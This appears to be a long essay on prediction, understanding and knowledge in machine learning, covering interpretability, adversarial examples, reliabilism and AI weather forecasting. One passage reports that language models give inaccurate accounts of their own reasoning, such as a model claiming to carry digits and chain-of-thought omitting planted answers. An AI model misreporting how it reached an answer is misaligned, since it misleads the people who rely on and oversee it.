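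Agreement under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient. An investigator should also check that removing the supposed mechanism impairs the network's performance and that the agreement holds for new kinds of input. A single percentage can hide a mechanism that works perfectly on some inputs and fails on others, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting the inputs to find where an interpretation holds.

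### Choosing a level of detail

Several algorithms can pass the same tests because they describe the same process in more or less detail. In the task with two pairs, one algorithm might work out the left pair as a separate step and do everything else at once. This is consistent with the three-step version but leaves out some of its detail.

A full list of the classifier's parameters predicts every output exactly but explains nothing to a person. Hewitt and colleagues compare this with the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped every connection in its nervous system but still do not understand how it works. It is also not obvious where an exact description should stop, since below the parameters are the compiled code, the silicon and the atoms.

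Slogans are at the other extreme. Hewitt and colleagues give the example that the chess program AlphaZero readily gives up material for a positional advantage. Any chess player can understand this and may even learn from it, but can't use it to predict whether AlphaZero will sacrifice a knight on the next move. Similarly, knowing that "the classifier looks for spiky growths" doesn't let anyone predict what it will do if the spiky shape is an old scar, or if a rib hides half of it.

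The stairwell network avoids the dilemma because "on when exactly one switch is up" is both short and exact. For larger networks, people have to give up some accuracy, which can improve an explanation. Suppose a network follows the three-step algorithm except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. An algorithm that included this exception would fit the network perfectly. But the simpler algorithm lets people say that the network gave the wrong answer because it misjudged the faces. Geiger and colleagues argue that the right description depends partly on which new cases people need to predict. A doctor, for example, may need to know only that old scars cause false alarms.

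### What a traced circuit explains

Intermediate descriptions of this kind exist. One is the three-step algorithm in the rotated network. *Parasite Features* contains another: its tests also identified a genuine mechanism by which a language model makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. In one project, researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and studied how it plans rhymes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, to add the numbers, the model combined features that calculate with others that work like entries in a table, such as "add something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school.

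The reasoning that language models write out before they answer is also an unreliable guide to how they reach the answer. Barez and colleagues report that when two models from 2025 were given a planted answer, their written reasoning mentioned using it only about 25% and 39% of the time. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that the wording of the reasoning steps only partly reveals which steps mattered.

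These successes are a reason for optimism. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that some networks start by memorising examples and later replace this with a general method, at about the time they begin to handle new cases well. If that is common, the networks that predict best may often contain something compact enough for people to find. So far, though, the clearest results concern small networks or narrow tasks that people already knew how to solve, unlike the classifier's task.

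Even a complete account of the classifier might not explain cancer. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, points out that scientists do not use a network's parameters to represent anything in the phenomenon they study. Examining those parameters is therefore not a way of studying tumours, as examining the equation for a weight bouncing on a spring is a way of studying the spring. Boge's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2020 a staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding game, wrote that AlphaFold "hasn't directly increased our understanding of how protein sequence relates to structure". Later that year AlphaFold's successor matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements for two thirds of the proteins in a major test.

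Boge adds that a network may succeed because of features for which no human yet has a concept. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. An "actually smart Hans" would be a network that had found something real in the data that its trainers could not recognise.

Scientists can sometimes use what they already know to explain a pattern that a network's internals leave unexplained. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Helen Meskhidze's argument that cosmologists gain understanding from machine learning when they use it alongside simulations that already contain the relevant physics. Similarly, in radiology, if researchers traced the classifier from end to end and found that it responds to spiky edges, they still would not learn why spiky growths are so often cancerous. Doctors can explain that because pathologists have seen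 tumours growing into the surrounding tissue under the microscope.

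## When a pattern is really there

If the classifier relied on a property of the scans that no doctor recognised, rather than on spiky edges, doctors would first have to determine whether there was a real pattern to explain. People see faces in clouds and winning streaks at roulette, so seeing a pattern is poor evidence that it exists, and failing to see one may be equally poor evidence that there is none.

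### Shorter than a list

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a test for patterns that does not depend on impressions. Data contain a pattern if there is a description of them shorter than a list of every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Dennett used the test in an argument about whether beliefs and intentions are real, but explained it with printed dots.

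A row of 1,000 dots alternates between ten black and ten white, except that 10 dots are the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 1,000 bits, one per dot. A shorter message gives the rule for the stripes and the positions of the exceptions. Each position takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the ten exceptions take about 100. Even if the rule takes another 50, the message is about 150 bits long instead of 1,000, so the stripes are a real pattern.

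With 100 wrong dots, listing the exceptions alone takes about 1,000 bits, so this method saves nothing. But the test is whether *any* shorter description exists, and one does. There are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose 100 dots from 1,000. If the sender and receiver number these choices in an agreed order, about 464 bits are enough to identify the right one. With 500 wrong dots, this takes about 995 bits, and describing the rule uses up the small saving. Dennett printed a frame like this with the same program that had produced clearly striped ones. The program started with stripes, but the noise erased them.

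The sender and receiver must agree on their code in advance. Otherwise they could name this row "A" and send a single letter. Dennett points out that a code with a name for every possible row would need names as long as the rows.

Trained models don't fit the test well. If each of the lung classifier's 20 million parameters takes 32 bits, the network takes 640 million bits, whereas a list of the yes-or-no diagnoses for its 100,000 training scans takes 100,000. The network is therefore a very inefficient summary of those diagnoses. But unlike the list, it would also save part of a bit on each new patient's diagnosis for as long as the hospital kept scanning. Dennett also describes real patterns in terms of betting, which suits models better. People who bet on a real pattern, and allow for some errors, do better than chance.

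More than one pattern in the same data can be real. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the stripes and tolerates the dots that don't fit as noise, and Brown, who has found a complicated regularity in that noise and makes fewer mistakes. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that his pattern is easier to use and is making him just as rich. Dennett accepts both patterns as real. Similarly, a doctor who relies on spiky edges and a network that relies on something doctors regard as noise could both be right.

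A pattern can also be real without being visible to people. Human eyes have machinery for detecting edges, so stripes stand out even in a fairly noisy picture. Dennett notes that if someone translated the picture's dots into a code with one symbol for every four dots, a reader could hardly tell the result from a random string. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that people miss.

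### Green and grue

Even a very short description of past data doesn't determine what comes next. The rules "ten black, ten white, for ever" and "ten black, ten white up to dot 1,000, then black for ever" fit the first 1,000 dots equally well, but their predictions first differ at dot 1,011.

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say what is wrong with the second kind of rule. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours for an emerald first dug up in 2051.

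Goodman answered the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date by adding a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. People who had grown up with these words would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before 2050, and bleen otherwise", so to them green would be the property with a date in its definition. Counting bits has the same problem, because each rule is shorter in its own language. Changing languages alters the length of a description by at most the length of a dictionary between them. That is small compared with the bits saved by describing a long row of stripes as a pattern, but it can easily change which of two rules is shorter when they differ by one clause.

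Testing a model on withheld examples doesn't solve this problem if those examples are also from before 2050. The networks that relied on the colour of digits instead of their shape made no errors on such a test.

Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched in their habits of classifying and predicting. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution favoured ancestors who noticed properties worth tracking. Either account might justify some trust in human preferences, but a network has neither ancestors nor an inherited vocabulary. When it relies on a regularity no person would have chosen, it may be making a mistake like expecting blue emeralds, or it may have found something people are badly equipped to notice. Quine expected sciences to gradually discard people's inborn sense of similarity as they matured.

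### Changes that nobody can see

The best evidence about which of these is happening comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference. A network that had correctly classified the original classified the altered version as a gibbon.

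To make an adversarial example, an attacker uses the same kind of slopes as in training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the parameters. Each change can be tiny because the effects add up. Suppose a network multiplied each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph, all between 0 and 1, by 0.01 or −0.01 and added the results. Shifting every number by 0.03 in the direction that increases the total would increase it by about 0.9, although each shift would contribute only 0.0003.

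An image that fools one network often fools another trained separately, which would be surprising if each network had its own random faults. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks had learned the same faint but genuine regularities. Many researchers had taken these failures for bugs, perhaps the result of overfitting.

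They define a feature f as a function that gives each image x a number, with an average of zero over all images. The label y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, and robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed to every image. Suppose the average is 0.8 for one feature and an attacker can lower it by 0.1, while it is 0.3 for another and an attacker can lower it by 0.5. The first drops to 0.7 and still indicates the right label on average. The second drops to −0.2 and indicates the wrong one, so it is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training does not discourage use of the second feature, because it reduces the error on unaltered images.

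To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They then altered each training photograph very slightly, so that the classifier put it in a different class, and relabelled it with that class. They chose the new classes at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other moved every class along by one, so that cats became "deer" and dogs "frogs". To a person, the results looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment with photographs from the larger ImageNet collection.

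| Training images | Accuracy on normal photographs, ten classes | Accuracy on normal photographs, ImageNet set |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels moved along by one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the most striking because the visible content of those training images always pointed to the wrong answer. A network that had learned what the visible animals looked like would have labeled every unaltered photograph of a cat as a deer. To get 43.7% right, the network must have learned largely from the invisible alterations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

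### Features, and bugs too

The result still holds, although critics have narrowed it. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the images with random labels contained some ordinary, robust information about the correct labels. A simple classifier trained on only the robust features of those images scored 23.5% on normal photographs. When trained on the images with shifted labels, the same kind of classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. The original figure for shifted labels, though the lower of the two, is therefore the better evidence.

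Eric Wallace worried instead that the first classifier, which had learned from correct labels, might simply have passed its knowledge to the second through the alterations. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the researchers agreed that something had passed between the classifiers, but said this was their point. If the alterations had exploited only faults specific to the first classifier, the second would have learned those faults and done badly on normal photographs.

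Some adversarial examples do exploit such faults. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered images so that they fooled one network while ten similar networks still gave the right answer. A newly trained network gave the same wrong answer for 52.1% of images altered in the standard way, but for only 0.8% of Nakkiran's. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment, a network trained on the standard altered images reached 23.7% accuracy on normal photographs, and one trained on the new images reached 2.5%. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, and said they had never meant that *all* adversarial examples come from useful features.

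Nakkiran also called their definition vacuous because, for any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real images. A measure of furriness could work normally on every photograph but reverse itself for some combination of pixels that no camera produces. This is the grue problem again, with odd pixels in place of a date. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) raised the related difficulty that a feature can mix a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition includes such mixtures, but their experiment rules them out as the explanation. If mixtures were the explanation, an attack would flip only the useless part, and the useful part would still go with the wrong label, so a network trained on the shifted labels would fail on normal photographs.

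Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the original experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then estimated how many adversarial examples are bugs by checking whether each alteration also changed the answers of four other networks, trained identically from different random starting points. When the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of the successful alterations hardly affected the other networks. When the limit was 8 steps, the share fell to 0.2%. Small attacks therefore often exploit the faults of one network, while larger ones mostly use features that the networks share. When images made to exploit bugs were slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured, the attacked network went back to the right answer about 86% of the time, whereas standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label about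 95% of the time.

### What the invisible features could be

Some non-robust features may be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could imitate the faint trace of whiskers that a network relies on without drawing anything a person would call whiskers.

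Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation, based on evidence that a network can represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Normally only a few features are active at once, so the overlaps do little harm. But if twenty features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, an attacker who raises each by 0.5 adds 1 to "cat", even though the image shows no cat. In small artificial networks, they found that more overlap generally made attacks more damaging, and that training on attacked images reduced the overlap. They suggest that the mislabelled photographs taught the second network something because the alterations were combinations of useful features. If so, the useful information would be real, but the odd combinations would come from how the first network stored the features.

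The two accounts are compatible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), researchers built artificial data with known fragile features. Training a network against attacks made it drop exactly those features, which left fewer to pack together.

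It is more doubtful that non-robust features are widely useful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the others, which used no labels, included filling in missing parts of a picture and removing noise from it. The researchers then tested how useful the learned features were for classification, compared with those learned from normal images. In the worst of the four cases, the robust features kept 79% of the normal performance and the non-robust ones 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning. This is good evidence that the features have narrow uses, but a shortcut that predicts the labels of new photographs is still a pattern in those photographs and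 labels.

### Artefacts that carry information

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the debate to Goodman's problem and suggests that some of these features may be artefacts, rather than random noise or properties of the things in the pictures. Artefacts are regular patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and an instrument or a method of processing. The Doppler effect, for example, makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes, though the horn itself does not change. Someone who didn't know about the effect would draw a false conclusion about the horn, but meteorologists who understand it use it to measure movement in storms.

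Whether an artefact misleads can depend on what someone wants to know. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. In a recording of a heartbeat, the overshoot could help a doctor time the beats, because it marks where the signal jumps. But it would give a false voltage to someone calibrating a pacemaker.

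Lung scans could contain a similar pattern. Suppose the scanner's software sharpens edges and leaves a faint halo around dense growths, and dense growths are more often cancerous. A network that used the halo would predict cancer better than chance, even in new patients. Unlike the scanner's name, the halo carries information about the growth. But it would disappear if the hospital changed its software, and a pathologist would not find it in the tumour.

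Buckner recommends looking for the same feature with many methods, since an artefact of one method should disappear under another. By this standard, the evidence on non-robust features is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of several designs could learn from the same mislabelled photographs, but Li and colleagues found that the features lose most of their usefulness when the way of learning changes. Buckner also warns against dismissing everything people can't see. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniform to most humans.

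The features in the shifted-label experiment pass Dennett's test, whether or not they are artefacts. Anyone who bet on that network's answers at odds set for random guessing would make money. It doesn't matter that no person would have found the features by looking. But passing the test does not make a pattern worth knowing about. The halo would be as real as the stripes, and a radiologist might use it to decide which patients to recall, but it would not help a biologist who wanted to know how tumours grow.

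## Whether a reliable prediction is knowledge

Suppose the lung classifier uses the halo to flag a patient's scan as cancerous, the radiologist believes the result, and the patient does have cancer. The radiologist's belief is true, but hardly anyone thinks truth is enough for knowledge, since a lucky guess can also be true. Philosophers disagree about what else is required. Many require justification, meaning reasons the believer could give. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman's work in the 1970s, instead require that the belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe it.

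It also matters who is supposed to have the knowledge. The classifier is a poor candidate, because knowing something normally involves believing it, and it is doubtful that a network that turns scans into probabilities believes anything. The radiologist has a belief but may never have seen the test results, and the people who have seen them are spread across the manufacturer, the hospital and the regulator. Particle physicists are used to relying on one another's checks. One of them, Caterina Doglioni, told Malone that large review committees check "basically everything that goes on". If the radiologist knows that the patient has cancer, it is partly because other people have done the checking, much as a reader can know the date of a battle from an encyclopaedia.

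### Knowing without knowing how

Hatcheries employ people to separate female chicks from males soon after they hatch. Philosophers tell a simplified story in which an experienced sorter is nearly always right but has no idea how, though real sorters can say something about what they look for. It would be strange to say that the sorter in this story does not know which chicks are female.

In 1973 the philosopher David Armstrong proposed that some beliefs count as knowledge because a law-like connection ties them to the facts, much as a working thermometer's reading is tied to the temperature. A working thermometer shows 20 °C because the room is at 20 °C, and it would have shown 25 °C if the room had been at 25 °C. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C is right only when the room happens to be at that temperature. A thermometer has no knowledge, but someone who reads a working one can know the temperature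 without having heard of thermal expansion.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result computational reliabilism. They argued that a person is justified in believing a claim because a reliable simulation produced it, even if the person doesn't understand the simulation. Buijsman and Durán (2024) extend this view to trained models in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*.

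Durán and Formanek list several indicators of reliability beyond a good score. Verification checks that the program carries out the intended calculation, and validation compares its results with the world. Robustness analysis tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions. The other indicators are the history of successful and unsuccessful uses and the judgement of experts. A hospital could gather most of this evidence about its classifier without tracing how it reached any of its predictions. Verification is the hardest part, because the code can multiply and add correctly while nobody knows what rule the network has learned.

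### Reliable people with no reason to think so

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has the power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief irrational because, from his own point of view, Norman had no reason to think it true, and concluded that Norman does not know where the President is.

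Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp is closer to the case of a machine. A surgeon has secretly put a tiny device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and it is, but he has never checked such thoughts and does not wonder where they come from. Lehrer held that Truetemp has correct information without knowledge, because he has no idea that the information is correct.

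A radiologist with a tested classifier is in a better position than either man. If Truetemp compared his thoughts with a wall thermometer every day for a year and they always agreed, he would have an excellent reason to trust the next thought, even if he never learned about the device in his head. The classifier's results on withheld scans give the radiologist the same kind of reason. The chick sorter probably has one too, since the hatchery finds out about mistakes when the chicks grow up.

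This reply allows that the radiologist has knowledge, but it also accepts part of BonJour's point. Suppose two hospitals install the same classifier, and only one has seen any test results. A strict reliabilist would say that the radiologists at both hospitals know which patients have cancer, because the process is equally reliable at each. Few patients would accept this from the hospital that had seen no results. In practice people rely on evidence of reliability, so what that evidence covers matters a great deal.

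### Which record counts

Suppose the hospital has tested the classifier on 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have lungs scarred by an old infection.

| Patients | Number | Correct results | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without scars | 9,500 | 9,215 | 97% |
| With scars | 500 | 285 | 57% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

If the classifier flags cancer in the next patient, who has scarred lungs, a radiologist who looks only at the bottom row will be quite confident in the result. One who looks at the middle row will consider the result little better than chance and order another test. If the patient does have cancer, both may believe it, but it is hard to say that either knows it from the classifier. The first had a good reason for the belief but was lucky that the result was right.

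A classifier that was right about every unscarred patient and wrong about every scarred one would be even worse, but it would also score 95% overall.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many groups, the success rate differs between them, and reliabilism alone does not determine which rate matters. Choosing the narrowest group does not solve the problem, because narrower groups contain less evidence, and the narrowest, which contains only the new patient, contains none. With 500 patients, the 57% is accurate to within about four percentage points. If only ten of them were also under 40, and the classifier was right about six, its true success rate for such patients could be anywhere between about 30% and 85%.

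Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that computational reliabilism does not determine the range of cases in which a model is reliable. They describe a network that replaced part of a climate model and was highly accurate in tests, but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 °C, beyond anything in its training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh attributes such failures to networks' lack of any representation of the physical processes. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado likewise want trust in simulations to rest on established theory as well as on evidence and good engineering. This requirement may be too strict, since the hatchery has no theory of its sorter. But unlike a success rate, a theory can help to show which new cases resemble the old ones.

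Some prediction problems involve few rare cases. Buijsman and Durán cite biologists who attribute the success of AlphaFold 2 to an essentially complete library of the structures of single protein domains, the units that make up larger proteins. Almost any new domain therefore resembles one in the library. Weather forecasting involves more rare cases, particularly as the climate warms.

### Storms and heat without a precedent

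By ordinary measures, machine-learning weather models now have an excellent record. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reported in September that Google DeepMind's model had predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than any other publicly available guidance that year, and had also beaten the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

An experiment on a different model, FourCastNet, provides the clearest evidence that a good record can mislead. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without the strongest tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5). The two versions forecast global weather about equally well. The researchers then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from later years.

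Storms are stronger when the pressure at their centre is lower. The second version's training data included no tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, and its forecasts barely went below 980, whereas the real storms fell below 970. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Nothing in the output indicated a problem. The researchers trained a third version after removing the same amount of data at random, and it did much better, so the shortage of data did not cause the failure.

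A user who judged the second version by its global record would have been like the radiologist who read only the bottom row of the table. But the right reference class depends on what the user wants to predict about the storm, as well as on the storm itself. The second version predicted the *paths* of tropical cyclones about as well as the version with full training, probably because the large-scale winds that steer storms are not rare.

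Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in leading models. They collected every case in 2020 in which the heat, cold or wind at some place broke the record for 1979 to 2017, including 162,751 heat records. Most of the machine-learning models beat the leading European physics-based model across all weather, but the physics-based model forecast the records more accurately at almost every forecast range. The machine-learning models' errors grew steadily the further the weather went beyond the old record, as if there were a soft limit on how extreme their forecasts could be.

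Part of this gap may come from the kind of forecast that Zhang and colleagues compared. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 °C or 40 °C. A forecast of 35 °C has a squared error of 25 either way, whereas a forecast of 40 °C has a squared error of 0 or 100, which averages 50. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours the average, 35 °C, which will not occur. If the local record is 38 °C, the model will not forecast a new one, even though the chance of one is 50%. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that it is unfair to compare such averages with a single run of a physics-based model, which follows one possible course of the weather.

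The choice of cases can also distort a comparison. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* that scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred rewards a forecaster who predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and the physics-based model still did better when they selected cases in which the forecast itself broke the record. But when Biegert and colleagues converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities and scored all the days, the machine-learning models did better in most settings.

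Wessel and colleagues avoided averages by testing models that produce dozens of forecasts for the same day, which users can convert into probabilities. They compared two of these models with the European physics-based set of 50 forecasts for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than all the physics-based forecasts, while 9–17% were hotter than all the forecasts from Google's WeatherNext 2, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For forecasts made three days ahead, records happened 1.48 times as often as the physics-based forecasts implied, but 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 implied.

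The last comparison bears on the reference-class problem. Someone who can't know whether tomorrow will break a record may still know that the chance is 30%, provided that records follow about 30% of such forecasts. Wessel and colleagues checked this specifically for record heat, so good results on ordinary days could not mask poor results for records.

Wessel and colleagues' evidence covers one year and one variable, and part of it depends on what counts as a record. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but only 317,268 appear in both. The machine-learning models lost much of their lead and fell behind on some scores when measured against the first reconstruction, but they led again when measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations. Wessel and colleagues also accept that the models may still have trouble going beyond their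 training data. Physics World reported that Zhang's team was also testing the newer kind of model.

Hurricane forecasts are similarly mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the physics-based forecasts did. But it tended to underestimate the storms' strongest winds. A family in Florida could therefore know from such a forecast that a hurricane would probably come ashore nearby, but have much weaker grounds for believing that their roof would hold.

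It is also hard to tell in advance which events lack a precedent. Versions of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones from one ocean basin, but with those from others, had some success predicting Category 5 storms there. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. A storm that is new to a region can therefore resemble storms in the model's training data. Someone who knew which features the model uses might be able to tell which of these storms it will predict well. An opaque model's good record is still evidence that its predictions are reliable, but the opacity makes it harder to tell which events they are reliable for.

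The model also belongs to more than one class. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, warns that machine-learning hurricane models differ, so the success of Google DeepMind's model is poor evidence that its competitors are reliable. Developers also keep replacing their models, and people may trust an upgrade because of its predecessor's record before it has been shown to be reliable.

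### Trust where nobody can look up the answer

Forecasters find out within days whether they were right, but astronomers can't directly compare their pictures of a black hole with the black hole itself. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* nevertheless argues that astronomers could rely on opaque models, given the right checks.

The paper starts with an easier case, the search for asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Researchers trained a network on 1,488 trails that volunteers had marked, then ran it on the whole archive. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, of which experts confirmed 1,701. An astronomer who relied on the network alone would have accepted nearly 800 trails that the experts did not confirm. The final catalogue is trustworthy because experts, who could recognise a trail by sight, checked the network's candidates.

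Black holes are a harder case because many different pictures fit the data from the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio dishes around the world with large gaps between them. To produce its published pictures, the team compared several conventional methods for filling the gaps. The methods generally agreed on a bright ring but disagreed about the positions of bright spots on it, so the team treated the spots as artefacts. The paper proposes that a machine-learning method could be used alongside the others and judged in the same way. Its builders should train it on a wide range of physically possible sources, keep track of any bias they introduce, and test it first on objects that astronomers have already studied by other means. For other objects, astronomers should believe its results only where independent methods agree.

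The demand for varied training data comes partly from a failure in cosmology. Researchers trained a model to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, and it came within about 10%. But a model trained on galaxies from one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another. Testing it on withheld galaxies from the first family would not have revealed the problem.

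Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence if they share the same faults. If three models are each wrong in 10% of cases, all three will be wrong together in 0.1% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10% if they always fail on the same cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the machine-learning weather models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data. Agreement among three such models about a heatwave therefore provides less support for the forecast than agreement between one of them and a physics-based model.

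These conditions are sensible, but they limit what astronomers can establish with an opaque model alone. The model can speed up work that people could check in other ways. The team badly needs that speed, because the picture it published in 2025 came from data collected in 2021. If a model shows a detail that no independent method can detect, astronomers have a hypothesis about the black hole but do not yet know that the detail is there.

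### Instrument or witness

People often rely on instruments and other people without understanding them, but for different reasons. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that biologists can trust a microscope without knowing much optics, because they can check it against things they have seen or made by other means. A witness in court usually has no measured success rate, so the jury asks how the witness knows, whether the light was good, and whether the witness has a reason to lie. A good witness will also say, without being asked, if it was too dark to see a face.

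Little of this applies to the lung classifier, which has no reputation to lose if it makes a mistake. A language model can answer a lawyer's questions, but its account of its own reasoning may not match the calculation, as in the tests with planted answers. Cross-examining it can expose a contradiction or produce a claim that someone can check, but can't replace a record of correct answers.

Although the classifier is an instrument, the people who tested it are witnesses to its reliability. When a manufacturer states that it tested the classifier on 10,000 patients, a radiologist who has not seen the data relies on that statement. The radiologist can reasonably ask who the patients were, how many had scarred lungs, and whether the company left out any bad results.

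The comparison with instruments also has a weakness, because nobody can yet state the range of conditions in which a large network is reliable. Anyone who knows how a mercury thermometer works can tell that it will fail below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, even if nobody has ever tried it. A large network's limits depend on features that people have only partly identified. Developers can test it on one kind of case after another, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones, but they have to think of the kinds first. A forecaster who faces a storm unlike those in the tests therefore has good reason to keep a physics-based model running beside the network. If the two disagree, the network's better average accuracy does not show which one to believe.

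## What explanation and understanding require beyond prediction

If the lung classifier correctly flags a patient's scan and the patient asks, "Why do I have cancer?", a probability of 90% doesn't answer the question, however accurate the classifier has been. An explanation answers a question about why something happened or is true, and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what it must contain that a prediction need not.

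### Flagpoles and shadows

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that an explanation need contain nothing more than a prediction does. On their account, people explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and the circumstances. For example, a pipe burst last night because it was full of water, the temperature fell to −10 °C, and freezing water expands with more force than the pipe could withstand. Anyone who knew all this yesterday evening could have predicted the burst by the same argument. Explanations and predictions would therefore have the same form, and differ only in whether people give the argument before or after they learn of the event.

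Hempel later distinguished the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction from the claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first but left the second open, partly because of the small white spots that appear inside the cheeks shortly before a measles rash. The spots predict the rash well but don't explain it, since the virus produces both.

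The best-known counterexample, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, uses a flagpole. With the sun 45° above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground. Anyone can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and the deduction explains why the shadow is that long. Anyone can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, just as reliably, but this doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high, since it is that high because somebody ordered a pole of that height.

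James Woodward argues that an explanation must support correct answers about what would happen if things were different. Cutting the flagpole down to 5 metres would shorten its shadow to 5 metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on the end of it would leave the pole unchanged. Deducing the pole's height from the shadow's length therefore doesn't explain the height, because it wrongly implies that shortening the shadow would shorten the pole.

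Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher thought instead that explanations unify facts that had seemed unrelated. Newton, for example, derived the orbits of planets, the fall of apples and the tides from a few laws. People already explain the sizes of things, including things that cast no shadow, by how they grew or were made. On this view, deriving heights from shadows as well would add another kind of argument without accounting for anything new.

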